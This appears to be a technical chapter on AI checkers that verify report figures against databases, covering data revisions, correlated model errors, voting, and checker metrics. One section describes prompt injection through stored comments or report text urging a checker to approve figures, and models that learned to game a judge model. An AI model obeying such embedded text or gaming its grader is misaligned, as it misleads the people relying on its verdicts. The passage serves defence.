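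The explanation given with a verdict can also reveal restricted information. For example, "Not enough information, because you can't read the table of planned shop closures" reveals that such a plan exists. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which examines agents that query company data, counts the wording of access denials as part of the security boundary. But a verdict with no explanation doesn't help the person investigating a flag, so someone with full access has to be able to open the service's own record of the query.

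For figures like the retailer's revenue, the account with all the rows and few columns is probably the best choice, because the checker can still write its own queries and people can inspect those queries. The verdict-only service makes more sense for salaries or medical records, where exposing even a few rows could do harm.

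## When the data has changed since the report was written

The retailer's report gave third-quarter revenue of $4.82 million, up 12%. Suppose customers then return goods worth $60,000, and the shop's software subtracts each refund from the original order. A checker that runs the queries again in November gets different results:

| | 5 October | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $4.82 million | $4.76 million |
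| Second-quarter revenue | $4.30 million | $4.30 million |
| Growth | 12.1% | 10.7% |

The checker flags both claims, though both were right when the report writer printed them.

### How past figures change

Past figures can also change for reasons other than refunds. A shop whose tills were offline may send its September orders in October. A clerk may correct a mistyped amount. The company may move a town from the East region to Central, which changes two regional figures but not the total. If customers have their records erased, their orders may disappear from past quarters.

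Delays in copying data have a similar effect. Companies often run reports on a copy of the database to avoid slowing down the original. If the copy is a day old, a checker that reads the original finds orders and refunds that weren't in the copy used for the report.

Police data changes in most of these ways. The Seattle Police Department's public dataset *SPD Crime Data* contains only finalised reports and updates once a day. Its records and classifications change as reports go through approval and investigation. The department's *Call Data* adds new records daily but gets a full refresh only twice a year, so a correction to an old record could take months to appear.

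Two annual reports show how large such revisions can be. The table compares the 2021 figures in the Seattle Police Department's *2021 Year-End Crime Report* (2022) with those for the same year in the Seattle Police Department's *Crime Report 2022* (2023):

| Crimes in 2021 | Published February 2022 | Published February 2023 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 5,340 | 5,393 | +1.0% |
| Property | 42,049 | 42,350 | +0.7% |
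| Rape (part of the violent total) | 253 | 270 | +6.7% |

The total for 2020, a year older, rose by only 0.1% over the same period. Revisions can also lower a count, because the police exclude offences they have concluded didn't happen, known as "unfounded" offences.

The earlier report said that rapes fell 6% in 2021, from 270 to 253. The 2021 figure has since been revised to 270, so the fall disappears unless the 2020 figure has changed too. When a report compares a new year with an older one, people have had more time to report crimes from the older year, which makes a fall in crime look larger than it is, or a rise look smaller.

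Refunds bias the retailer's growth figure upwards in the same way. By October, the second quarter's revenue reflects three months of refunds that the third quarter hasn't had yet. Suppose second-quarter revenue stood at $4.35 million on 5 July. Comparing the two quarters the same number of days after each ended gives growth of 10.8%, close to the 10.7% that the checker finds in November. The "up 12%" figure matched the data in October, but it was likely to fall as third-quarter refunds came in.

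### Relative dates

For a claim such as "revenue in the last 30 days", the checker should count back from the report's date, not from the day of the check. Theologitis and Suciu note that an assumption such as a wrong current date can introduce subtle errors into their checker's results. The result also depends on whether the 30 days include the report's date and which time zone applies. An order placed in Seattle at 6 p.m. on 4 October is dated 5 October in a database that uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

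Figures for "so far this year" cause a further problem, because data for the latest weeks are usually incomplete. Axios' *Early 2025 data shows crime dropping in Seattle* (2025) reported that the city was on track for about 22% fewer crimes than in 2024, based on the police dashboard's figures to 25 April. The Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026) reports an 18% fall for the full year. The pace may have changed after April, but the April count was probably also missing some late reports.

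People also repeat figures that have gone out of date. A September column, South Seattle Emerald's *Despite Seattle Police Being Understaffed, Crime Rates Are Decreasing* (2025), still gave the 2024 crime total as 45,884, the figure from April. By late August the dashboard showed 46,001, according to Dailyfly's *Seattle Ranks Fourth in National Crime Report, Officials Emphasize Improvements*.

### Reading the database as it was

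To test whether a figure was right when written, the checker needs the data the report writer used. In the retailer's record, the query ran at 09:14 but the data dates from 02:00. If the checker queried the original database as it stood at 09:14, the data would include seven hours of changes that the report writer never saw.

Some databases can then run the query on their earlier state. In Google's BigQuery, it looks like this:

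```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) / 100.0 AS revenue
FROM orders
  FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-10-05 02:00:00+00'
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND order_date <  '2026-10-01';
```

The WHERE lines select orders by the day the customer placed them. The SYSTEM_TIME line selects the version of the table that existed at 02:00 on 5 October. The query therefore returns $4.82 million even after the refunds.

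How long the old versions last depends on the product:

| Database | How to request an old state | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| BigQuery | `FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF` | 7 days by default, and at least 2 |
| Snowflake | `AT(TIMESTAMP => ...)` | 1 day by default, up to 90 in the Enterprise edition |
| SQL Server | `FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF` | No limit by default, but only for tables with versioning turned on, and only from that moment |
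| PostgreSQL | Nothing built in | |

A check on 20 November would be too late in BigQuery, and in Snowflake under the default setting, so the company has to save what it will need later. A copy of each query's result takes little space and shows how much the figure has changed since. But it can't show what revenue would have been without cancelled orders, because that calculation needs the individual rows. For an important report, it makes sense to save those rows as well, without the private columns.

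The retailer can also choose never to overwrite an amount. If it stores each refund as a new row with the time the database received it, a checker can rebuild the data as it stood at 02:00 on 5 October by leaving out every later row. This works in any database, including PostgreSQL, as long as nobody deletes or edits the older rows.

The checker's own queries should also read a single state of the database. By default, each PostgreSQL query reads the data as it stands when that query starts. Suppose the checker computes total revenue at 10:00 and gets $4.76 million, a $10,000 refund arrives at 10:01, and the checker adds up the regions at 10:02. The regions come to $4.75 million, and the checker may report a discrepancy that never existed. These commands prevent that:

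```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ, READ ONLY;
-- all the checker's queries go here
COMMIT;
```

Every query between the two commands reads the same snapshot, which PostgreSQL fixes when the first query runs. The database has to keep old versions of changed rows while the snapshot is open, so a checker that works for hours should use a saved copy instead. A snapshot covers only one database, so if a claim uses data from two, the checker should record a time for each.

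### Wrong when written, or outdated now

With access to both states, the checker can compare the printed figure with each:

| Printed figure | Data on 5 October | Data today | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.82 million | $4.82 million | $4.82 million | Right then and now |
| $4.82 million | $4.82 million | $4.76 million | Right when written, outdated now |
| $4.82 million | $4.76 million | $4.76 million | Wrong when written |
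| $4.82 million | $4.76 million | $4.82 million | Wrong when written, matches now because of a later change |
| $4.82 million | Not available | $4.76 million | Differs from today's data, not enough information about 5 October |

The team that maintains the report writer needs to compare the report with the old data. If the team counted outdated figures as mistakes, the same report would seem to get worse the longer they waited to check it. A manager who is setting next quarter's budget needs today's figure, even if the old one was right. The checker can serve both with a message such as "Correct on 5 October. Later refunds have reduced revenue to $4.76 million and growth to 10.7%."

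It can help to print the data's date in the report. For example, *LAPD Releases 2024 End of Year Crime Statistics* (Los Angeles Mayor's Office, 2025) puts "based off data as of 1/6/25" next to its homicide figures.

Test scores for checkers may not reflect any of these problems. *ClaimDB* pairs each claim with one fixed database, so the data doesn't change between the claim and the check.

### Did crime fall in Seattle in 2024?

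In the Seattle City Attorney's Office's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), dated April 2025, City Attorney Ann Davison wrote that 2024 "saw a reduction in property crime and violent crime". She gave no figures, but her letter links to the police dashboard. Thucy found small rises and rated the statement "Inaccurate". But Theologitis and Suciu downloaded the data months after Davison wrote, and the 2024 figures had grown in the meantime:

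| | Violent | Property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, on the dashboard in April 2025 | 5,394 | 40,490 | 45,884 |
| 2024, on the dashboard in late August 2025 | 5,408 | 40,593 | 46,001 |
| 2024, in Thucy's later check | 5,477 | 41,220 | 46,697 |
| 2023, in Thucy's later check | 5,435 | 40,951 | 46,386 |

The 2024 figures reported in April are lower than Thucy's 2023 figures, by 0.8% for violent crime and 1.1% for property crime, so revisions could have turned a fall into a rise. But the police may also have revised the 2023 figures, and the April news story doesn't give the dashboard's figures for that year. Davison's statement matched the dashboard only if later revisions added fewer than 41 violent crimes and fewer than 461 property crimes to 2023.

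Past revisions suggest this is possible. The 2023 figures were about as old in April 2025 as the 2020 figures were in February 2022, and the 2020 total rose by only 56 crimes over the following year.

The 2024 figures suggest the opposite. The total for that year rose by 117 between April and late August, then by another 696 before Thucy's check. Late reports usually become less frequent over time, so the second increase probably had another cause, such as a batch of reclassified crimes or a different dashboard setting. Theologitis and Suciu warn that "all" must be selected under "Precinct" to reproduce their counts, and the earlier readings may have left out crimes with no recorded precinct. If whatever caused the second increase also raised the 2023 total by 1.5%, that total was about 45,700 beforehand, and the April dashboard already showed a rise in total crime.

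Comparing figures taken a similar time after each year ended also suggests a rise from 2023 to 2024. According to The Center Square's *Seattle crime dropped 9% in 2023; police chief warns statistics are incomplete*, the police announced the 9% fall early in 2024. Taking 9% off the published 2022 total of 49,577 gives about 45,100 crimes for 2023, fewer than the 45,884 for 2024 on the April dashboard. Late reports had probably had a little longer to reach the 2024 figure, which could explain part of the gap.

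The choice of date could matter too. Thucy counted these crimes by offence date. Counting by report date would move some crimes from late 2024 out of that year's total and some from 2023 into it. Violent crime rose by only 42, so this could turn the rise into a fall, while reversing the rise of 269 in property crime would take a larger shift. Theologitis and Suciu don't give counts by report date, but replacing "offense_date" with "report_datetime" in their published query would produce them.

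Definitions can reverse the sign as well. Davison's letter also mentions "lower crime rates", and rates depend on population. OpenCrime's *Seattle, Washington Crime Rate*, which uses FBI data, has its own counts:

| FBI data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 5,858 | 5,891 |
| Property crimes | 37,781 | 38,061 |
| Population | 753,786 | 760,058 |
| Violent crimes per 100,000 people | 777.1 | 775.1 |
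| Property crimes per 100,000 people | 5,012.2 | 5,007.6 |

Both counts rose, but the population grew slightly faster, so both rates fell. The rates also fall, by less than 0.2%, if we divide Thucy's counts by the same populations. This supports the phrase "lower crime rates", but most readers would take "a reduction in property crime and violent crime" to mean fewer crimes.

The rise of 42 would probably become a fall if the police reports counted simple assault as violent crime. They count only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Axios' *Violent crime drops again in Washington state* (2025) gives figures from the state's police chiefs, in which simple assault in Seattle fell by more than 10% in 2024.

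If Davison's statement counts crimes, the data Thucy read contradict it, but the difference is less than 1%. The verdict on whether the statement was wrong when she wrote it should be "not enough information", because that depends on the 2023 figures the dashboard showed in April 2025.

An older copy of the data could narrow this down. One third-party copy of the City of Seattle's *SPD Crime Data* dates from 16 December 2024 and has both date columns. It doesn't cover all of 2024, but running Thucy's query on it would give the 2023 figures as they stood then. If they were already close to 5,435 and 40,951, the April dashboard probably did show a fall. If the total was nearer 45,700, the April figures probably showed a rise too.

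## When the checker confirms a wrong figure

A wrong figure passes the check when the checker's query returns the same wrong number. Suppose the retailer's finance team doesn't count cancelled orders as revenue, so the correct third-quarter figure is $4.61 million. The report writer includes those orders and prints $4.82 million. If the checker includes them too, it gets $4.82 million and returns "confirmed".

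### How both programs make the same mistake

The report writer and the checker can go wrong together because they have something in common:

| What they share | How both go wrong | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both take "revenue" to mean all orders, because that is the model's usual reading | The company's written definition |
| Schema description | Both rely on a column comment that wrongly says "amount" leaves out cancelled orders | A look at the rows themselves |
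| Definition | Both apply an official formula that lacks a filter | A total from outside the database, such as the finance team's books |

A second query works best for catching slips, such as a mistyped date, because two programs rarely make the same one. They are more likely to share a misunderstanding, since both read the same words and schema. *PV-SQL* (2026) cites earlier research in which at least 30% of errors in turning questions into SQL came from misunderstanding the schema or the question.

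### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. A simpler form compares two programs. The Airbus A310 used it in its flap controls, which disconnected if the two results differed by more than a set amount. Both designs rely on the versions failing independently, because two programs with the same fault will agree on the same wrong result.

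Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all of them ran on a million random inputs. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

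About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of the two. Knight and Leveson thought it more likely that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake than that the instructions were to blame, since they had corrected those after an earlier project used them.

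Their count probably overstates the danger for a figure checker. A version was counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two versions could fail on the same input but give different answers, which a comparison would have caught.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was again in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different agents and in different languages made this mistake.

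Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the total, and any two good programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs were wrong on each of them.

### The same wrong answer from different models

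Language models often agree on the wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

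Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the key for marking other models' answers. Each marker overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A checker that confirms a wrong figure has likewise made the same mistake as the report.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Multiple choice somewhat exaggerates this agreement, since there are only a few wrong options. A query can return any number, so two unrelated mistakes will seldom match. But if the original query and the checker's query both wrongly include cancelled orders, they will return the same figure and the checker will confirm it.

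Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, so that the correlation ρ between them is zero, both checkers accept 0.5% of false claims. If the second checker errs only where the first one does, both accept 5%, ten times as many. If ρ is 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept 2.1%.

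Using models from different developers made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading truth judgements from their internal activity. With one method, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in pairs from the same family and 8.9% in pairs from different families. With another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Errors were less correlated in mixed pairs, but each model's own error rate varied widely and mattered about as much as the correlation. It still makes sense to run the checker on a different model from the report writer, but not on a much less accurate one.

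Their paper also describes a test that needs no correct answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The test catches contradictions but not consistent misreadings. For example, a checker that mistakenly counts cancelled orders will consistently but wrongly accept "revenue was more than $4.7 million" and reject "revenue was less than $4.7 million".

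### A vote of three checkers

Suppose three checkers each get 10% of claims wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. Now suppose all three share one misreading on 5% of claims. Each is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so on the other 95% of claims each makes its own errors at a rate of about 5.3%:

| | Independent errors | One shared misreading |
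|---|---|---|
| All three share the misreading | 0% | 5.0% |
| At least two make separate errors | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Wrong majority | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% in the first case, but only to 5.8% in the second. In the second case, adding more checkers of the same kind can't bring the rate below 5%.

Most separate errors can't confirm a wrong figure, because the wrong votes must agree on a number and that number must be the one in the report. If one checker picks the wrong quarter and another leaves out a region, they get different numbers, and probably neither matches the report. But if all three checkers misread the claim in the same way, they get the same number. If the report writer made the same mistake, that number is in the report and the vote confirms it. If the writer read the claim correctly, the vote produces a false alarm.

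Lin and Tang's two-of-three vote in MM-ReportBench therefore protects well against separate slips and poorly against shared misreadings.

Research on voting bears this out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. To estimate how many independent votes a panel of *k* models is worth, Kohli uses

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

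where φ is the average correlation between the models' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, three checkers would be worth 1.7. The panel was right 72% of the time, when independent voters would have reached about 94%. Even its unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree on these questions too, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so the results for database figures should be better.

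Computer code is closer to SQL. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Taking a vote among three programs gave 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. This fell below 30% when the same model wrote all three.

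Voting also cannot pick the right answer if every voter is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That rate, 5.2%, is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Testing checkers two at a time can therefore underestimate how often a whole panel fails.

Voting is easier to justify for choosing among several attempts at a query. *ReToolSQL* (2026) runs 16 attempts, groups them by result and picks a query from the largest group, on the reasoning that correct queries return the same result while wrong ones tend to return different results. That holds when errors are random, but not when many attempts make the same misreading. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) reports that majority voting chose the wrong answer on 122 questions in one set of attempts and 100 in another,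 even though the candidates for each of those questions included a correct query.

A company can get more from several checkers by treating disagreement as a warning. *ClaimDB* used a strict version of this to build its benchmark. Three models from different companies reviewed each claim, and *ClaimDB* dropped the claim if any of them flagged it. With the retailer's three checkers and their shared misreading, at least one would be wrong on about 19% of claims, so the strict rule would send about that share of the correct figures to a person. That is probably too many except for important reports. A wrong figure that rests on the shared misreading would still pass, because all three checkers would confirm it.

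Knight and Leveson concluded that relying on chance to make programs different may not work. They pointed to hardware designers, who look for common causes of failure and design around them. For figures, this means giving the checkers different evidence. One could add up orders while another adds up payments that reached the bank. Cancelled orders that the retailer never charged for, or had refunded, would then make the two totals differ, even if both checkers ran on the same model.

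### Searching until something matches

A single checker can also confirm a wrong figure by trying many queries. Suppose each wrong query has a 5% chance of returning the claimed value by accident. The chance that at least one of *n* such queries matches is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Wrong queries tried | Chance of an accidental match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

If ten figures in a report are wrong and the checker tries ten wrong queries for each, it will confirm about four of them.

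The 5% is only an illustration. Few wrong queries will return exactly "$4.82 million", but many could return "12%" or "three regions". The rate also rises if the checker gets feedback on how close its result is, as CEDAR's agent does from "greater" and "smaller" hints.

The argument for searching, as AggChecker does, is that a query returning the printed number is more likely to be the one the writer meant. Jayasekara and Trummer support this with a comparison on the AggChecker claims. CEDAR, which uses the claimed value as a guide, had an F1 of 71.7%, while two standard prompts for writing SQL, which don't use it, reached 24%. But the standard prompts ran once on GPT-3.5, while CEDAR could also use stronger models, agents and repeated attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from using the claimed value.

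The argument also works only for correct figures, where each new attempt is another chance to find the intended query. The intended query can't return a wrong figure, so a checker that stops only at a match will run the right query, reject it and continue until a wrong one fits. It then confirms an error it was meant to catch.

A safer procedure keeps the claimed value out of the search:

1. The model writes a query from the sentence, with the claimed value masked, and from the company's definitions.
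2. If the query fails to run, the model may correct it, because an error message reveals nothing about the claimed value.
3. Software saves the query, and the model can no longer change it.
4. Software runs the saved query and compares the result with the claimed value.

After a mismatch, the checker can still search for a query that explains the printed figure, but it should add any match to the flag as a hint and not change the verdict. The flag could say, "The company's definition gives $4.61 million. The printed $4.82 million matches if cancelled orders count. The checker tried six other queries to find this." The number of attempts matters because a match on the first is much stronger evidence than a match on the sixth.

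A company that wants to keep the search can test it with false values. The company replaces $4.82 million with a number such as $4.67 million, runs the same search, and repeats this for many claims. If the search often finds a query that returns the false number, a match is weak evidence that a figure is correct.

The model's own confidence is a poor safeguard. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), a model revised its queries and then rated its confidence in 99% of them at 0.9 or higher, but the reported calibration error implies that only about half were right. Using a strong separate model to judge the queries was a better way to tell right ones from wrong ones than checking whether repeated attempts agreed.

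### Text that addresses the checker

A customer's comment stored in the database, or a passage in the report itself, could contain instructions to approve the figures. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so it can mistake the data for instructions.

This can happen without an outside attacker. Lin and Tang cite research in which models trained to satisfy a judge model learned to write answers that scored well without doing the task. Other strong judge models also scored these answers highly. A company that trains its report-writing model on the checker's verdicts could get the same result.

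Three defences limit the damage:

| Defence | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The checker changing the data | A wrong verdict |
| Treating data as data | Most stored text reaching the model, or passing for instructions | Some text still influencing the model |
| Comparison by ordinary code | Text persuading the checker that 4.61 equals 4.82 | The model writing the wrong query |

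Treating data as data means the software keeps database text separate from the model's instructions and labels it as content. Withholding text the model doesn't need is safer still. For example, if the database account can read only order numbers, dates, regions and amounts, customer comments can't reach the model through it.

The report is harder to keep away from the model, because the model has to read it to find the claims. Text in the report could lead the model to skip a figure, which would then get no verdict. Ordinary code can list every number in the report and flag any that doesn't appear in a claim. The checker should also show its SQL next to the verdict, as Thucy does, so that readers can spot a manipulated query.

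### Correct figures that mislead

The checker can also confirm a figure that is correct but misleading. "Revenue was up 12%" may be true when compared with the second quarter, but if that quarter was unusually weak, the increase is weak evidence of how the business is doing.

*Toward Computational Fact-Checking* (Wu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) offers a way to test for this. It treats a claim as a query whose parameters are choices someone made, such as the period or the group. The checker changes those choices, runs the query again and looks at how the conclusion changes. *Query Perturbation Analysis* (Yang, Agarwal and colleagues) stresses that the database stays the same throughout, so any difference comes from the choices alone.

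For the retailer's growth figure, one parameter is the baseline. Suppose the earlier quarters looked like this:

| Baseline | Revenue then | Change to $4.82 million |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 (the report's choice) | $4.30 million | +12.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.45 million | +8.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $5.10 million | −5.5% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $4.60 million | +4.8% |

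*Selecting Data to Clean for Fact Checking* (2019) explains three measures from this line of research, which suit the example well:

- **Bias** compares the claim with the average of the alternatives. The other three baselines give an average rise of 2.5%, far below 12.1%, so the claim isn't a fair picture of them.
- **Duplicity** counts the alternatives that give a stronger result than the claim. Here there are none, so the report used the most flattering baseline of the four.
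- **Fragility** reflects how easily a change of parameters weakens the claim. All three alternatives weaken it, and one turns the rise into a fall.

These results don't prove that anyone chose the baseline to mislead. Comparing a quarter with the one before it is common practice.

The choice of group can matter as much. Theologitis and Suciu moved the boundary of downtown Seattle by 200 metres and turned a 23% rise in violent crime into a 22% fall. A report could print either figure as the change "downtown", and a checker that used the same boundary would confirm it. In *ICheck*, Wu, Walenz and colleagues (2014) built a system that looks for such alternatives to counter misleading claims, and demonstrated it on claims about voting records in the US Congress.

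Some alternatives are more relevant than others. For a shop with a busy holiday season, the same quarter of the previous year is a fairer baseline than the fourth quarter. The alternatives also multiply quickly. Four baselines, six choices of region (each of the five, or all together) and two definitions of revenue give 48 versions of the growth figure. Among these, someone who wants to dispute a claim can probably find one that contradicts it, just as a checker that keeps searching can find one that agrees. The company should therefore choose a few standard comparisons before anyone sees the results, and use them for every report.

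The verdict on the figure should stay "confirmed", because the figure is right. The checker can add the comparison as a note: "Confirmed. Revenue rose 12.1% from the second quarter and 4.8% from the same quarter last year."

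## Measuring a checker and acting on what it flags

Before a company decides what to do with flagged claims, it needs to know how often the flags are right and how many wrong figures the checker misses. As in the Evergreen test, precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags. False alarms lower precision, and false confirmations lower recall.

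Jayasekara and Trummer measured both for CEDAR on the 392 claims that Jo and colleagues had collected to test AggChecker. CEDAR had a precision of 59.7% and a recall of 89.6%, compared with 36.2% and 70.8% for AggChecker. Neither paper prints the counts behind these percentages, but they aren't hard to recover. Jo and colleagues found that 12% of the claims were wrong, and 48 is the only number of wrong claims that fits both this share and AggChecker's recall (34 / 48 = 70.8%). The other counts follow from that:

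| | CEDAR | AggChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 43 | 34 |
| Wrong claims passed | 5 | 14 |
| Correct claims flagged | 29 | 60 |
| Correct claims passed | 315 | 284 |
| Precision | 43 / 72 = 59.7% | 34 / 94 = 36.2% |
| Recall | 43 / 48 = 89.6% | 34 / 48 = 70.8% |
| F1 | 71.7% | 47.9% |

F1 combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a checker can't score well by flagging nearly everything. Jo and colleagues also tried a simpler version of AggChecker that chose its queries by keywords alone. Its recall was 93.8%, but it flagged about 338 of the 392 claims, and its F1 was only 23.3%.

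Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure here because most of the claims were correct. A program that passed all 392 claims without running a query would have an accuracy of 87.8%. CEDAR's accuracy was 91.3%, and AggChecker's was 81.1%, lower than that program's.

Someone who reads "confirmed" next to a figure also needs to know what share of passed claims are wrong. This was 5 of 320 (1.6%) for CEDAR and 14 of 298 (4.7%) for AggChecker. All these results depend on only 48 wrong claims, so CEDAR's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 95%.

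### When few figures are wrong

About one claim in eight was wrong in this test. If a report writer makes fewer mistakes, the same checker's flags become less reliable, because there are fewer wrong figures to find and more correct ones to raise false alarms about. Let *π* be the share of claims that are wrong, *R* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct claims that the checker flags. Then

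precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

CEDAR's false-alarm rate was 29 / 344, or 8.4%. If its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, this is what happens with 1,000 figures:

| Share of figures that are wrong | Wrong figures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% | 110 | 74 | 60% |
| 5% | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 2% | 18 | 83 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 84 | 5% |

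If 2% of the figures are wrong, more than four in five flags are false alarms. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

The same effect appears in Jayasekara and Trummer's own results. On 100 claims about Wikipedia tables, CEDAR's precision was 87.9% and its recall was 85.3%. These percentages are consistent with CEDAR flagging 29 of 34 wrong claims and 4 of 66 correct ones. Recall was slightly lower than before, and the false-alarm rate was 6%, not much better than the earlier 8.4%. Precision was 28 points higher mainly because a larger share of the claims, about a third, were wrong.

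A company therefore can't take a checker's precision from a benchmark. It needs the checker's false-alarm rate and recall, and an estimate of the share of figures in its own reports that are wrong. In the DataSTORM audit, Liu and colleagues found that 10% of the figures didn't match their query results. At that rate, about 54% of CEDAR's flags would be right. This assumes that CEDAR would handle errors in AI-written reports as well as it handled journalists' errors, which nobody has tested.

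### Thirty models on ClaimDB

AggChecker's claims each come with a small dataset. *ClaimDB* tests checkers on larger databases, which average 11 tables and 4.6 million rows each. One such database written out as text would come to about 110 million tokens, far more than any model can read at once, so the checker has to run queries.

Its 80 databases come from the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, along with about 11,000 questions and their reference queries. The researchers built the claims in four steps:

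1. They kept the questions whose queries combine a lot of data, for instance by averaging, ranking or joining at least three tables. They dropped any query that returned more than ten rows.
2. They ran the remaining queries, which gave about 6,500 questions with answers.
3. GPT-5 read each question and answer and wrote claims that the answer supports, claims that it contradicts, and claims that the database can't settle.
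4. Three other models reviewed the claims, and the researchers dropped about 14% of them.

This left 53,368 claims. The claims that the database can't settle include opinions, "what if" statements and statements about things the database doesn't record. For the main test, the researchers drew about 1,000 claims, a third of each kind. They made the test harder by choosing "what if" claims and claims about unrecorded things that were close to the database's subject.

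They tested 30 models, each with one tool for running SQL and a limit of 20 calls per claim. Nine were smaller commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The other 21 were models with downloadable weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, seven Qwen models, eight from Mistral, two Llama models, two from Deep Cogito and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. The best, GPT-5-mini, reached 82.7% accuracy. Seventeen of the 30 scored below 55%, where guessing would give 33%. These are some of the results:

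| Model | Accuracy | Supported claims it confirmed | Contradicted claims it flagged | Unanswerable claims it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.7% | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% | 66.9% | 68.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5% | 57.7% | 65.6% | 10.7% |
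| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.6% | 6.0% | 4.8% | 98.2% |

The last column shows two opposite failures. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave a firm verdict when the database couldn't settle the claim, though they almost never returned "not enough information" when it could. The small Qwen models returned "not enough information" for most claims, including those they could have checked. *ClaimDB* describes this as a split between commercial and open models, but GPT-4.1-nano is an exception. It is a commercial model, yet it recognised 95% of the unanswerable claims and confirmed only 17% of the supported ones.

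Adding rules that force a checker to abstain may not help. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that checks claims against text and has rules for changing a verdict to "not enough information". Across 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, five corrected a mistake, and nine replaced one wrong verdict with another.

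The better models' mistakes on ClaimDB came mostly from deciding what to query and how to put the results together, not from SQL errors. The database ran 93% of GPT-5-mini's queries and 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, and failed queries were as common in right verdicts as in wrong ones. A checker can therefore log no errors and still get many verdicts wrong.

GPT-5-mini failed to confirm about a quarter of the claims that ClaimDB labels as supported, and it flagged nearly all of these as contradicted. If 2% of a report's figures were wrong, a false-alarm rate that high would mean that only about 7% of its flags were right. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower, because some of the claims labeled as supported are false. ClaimDB inherits incorrect reference queries from BIRD, and its own example also wrongly equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12".

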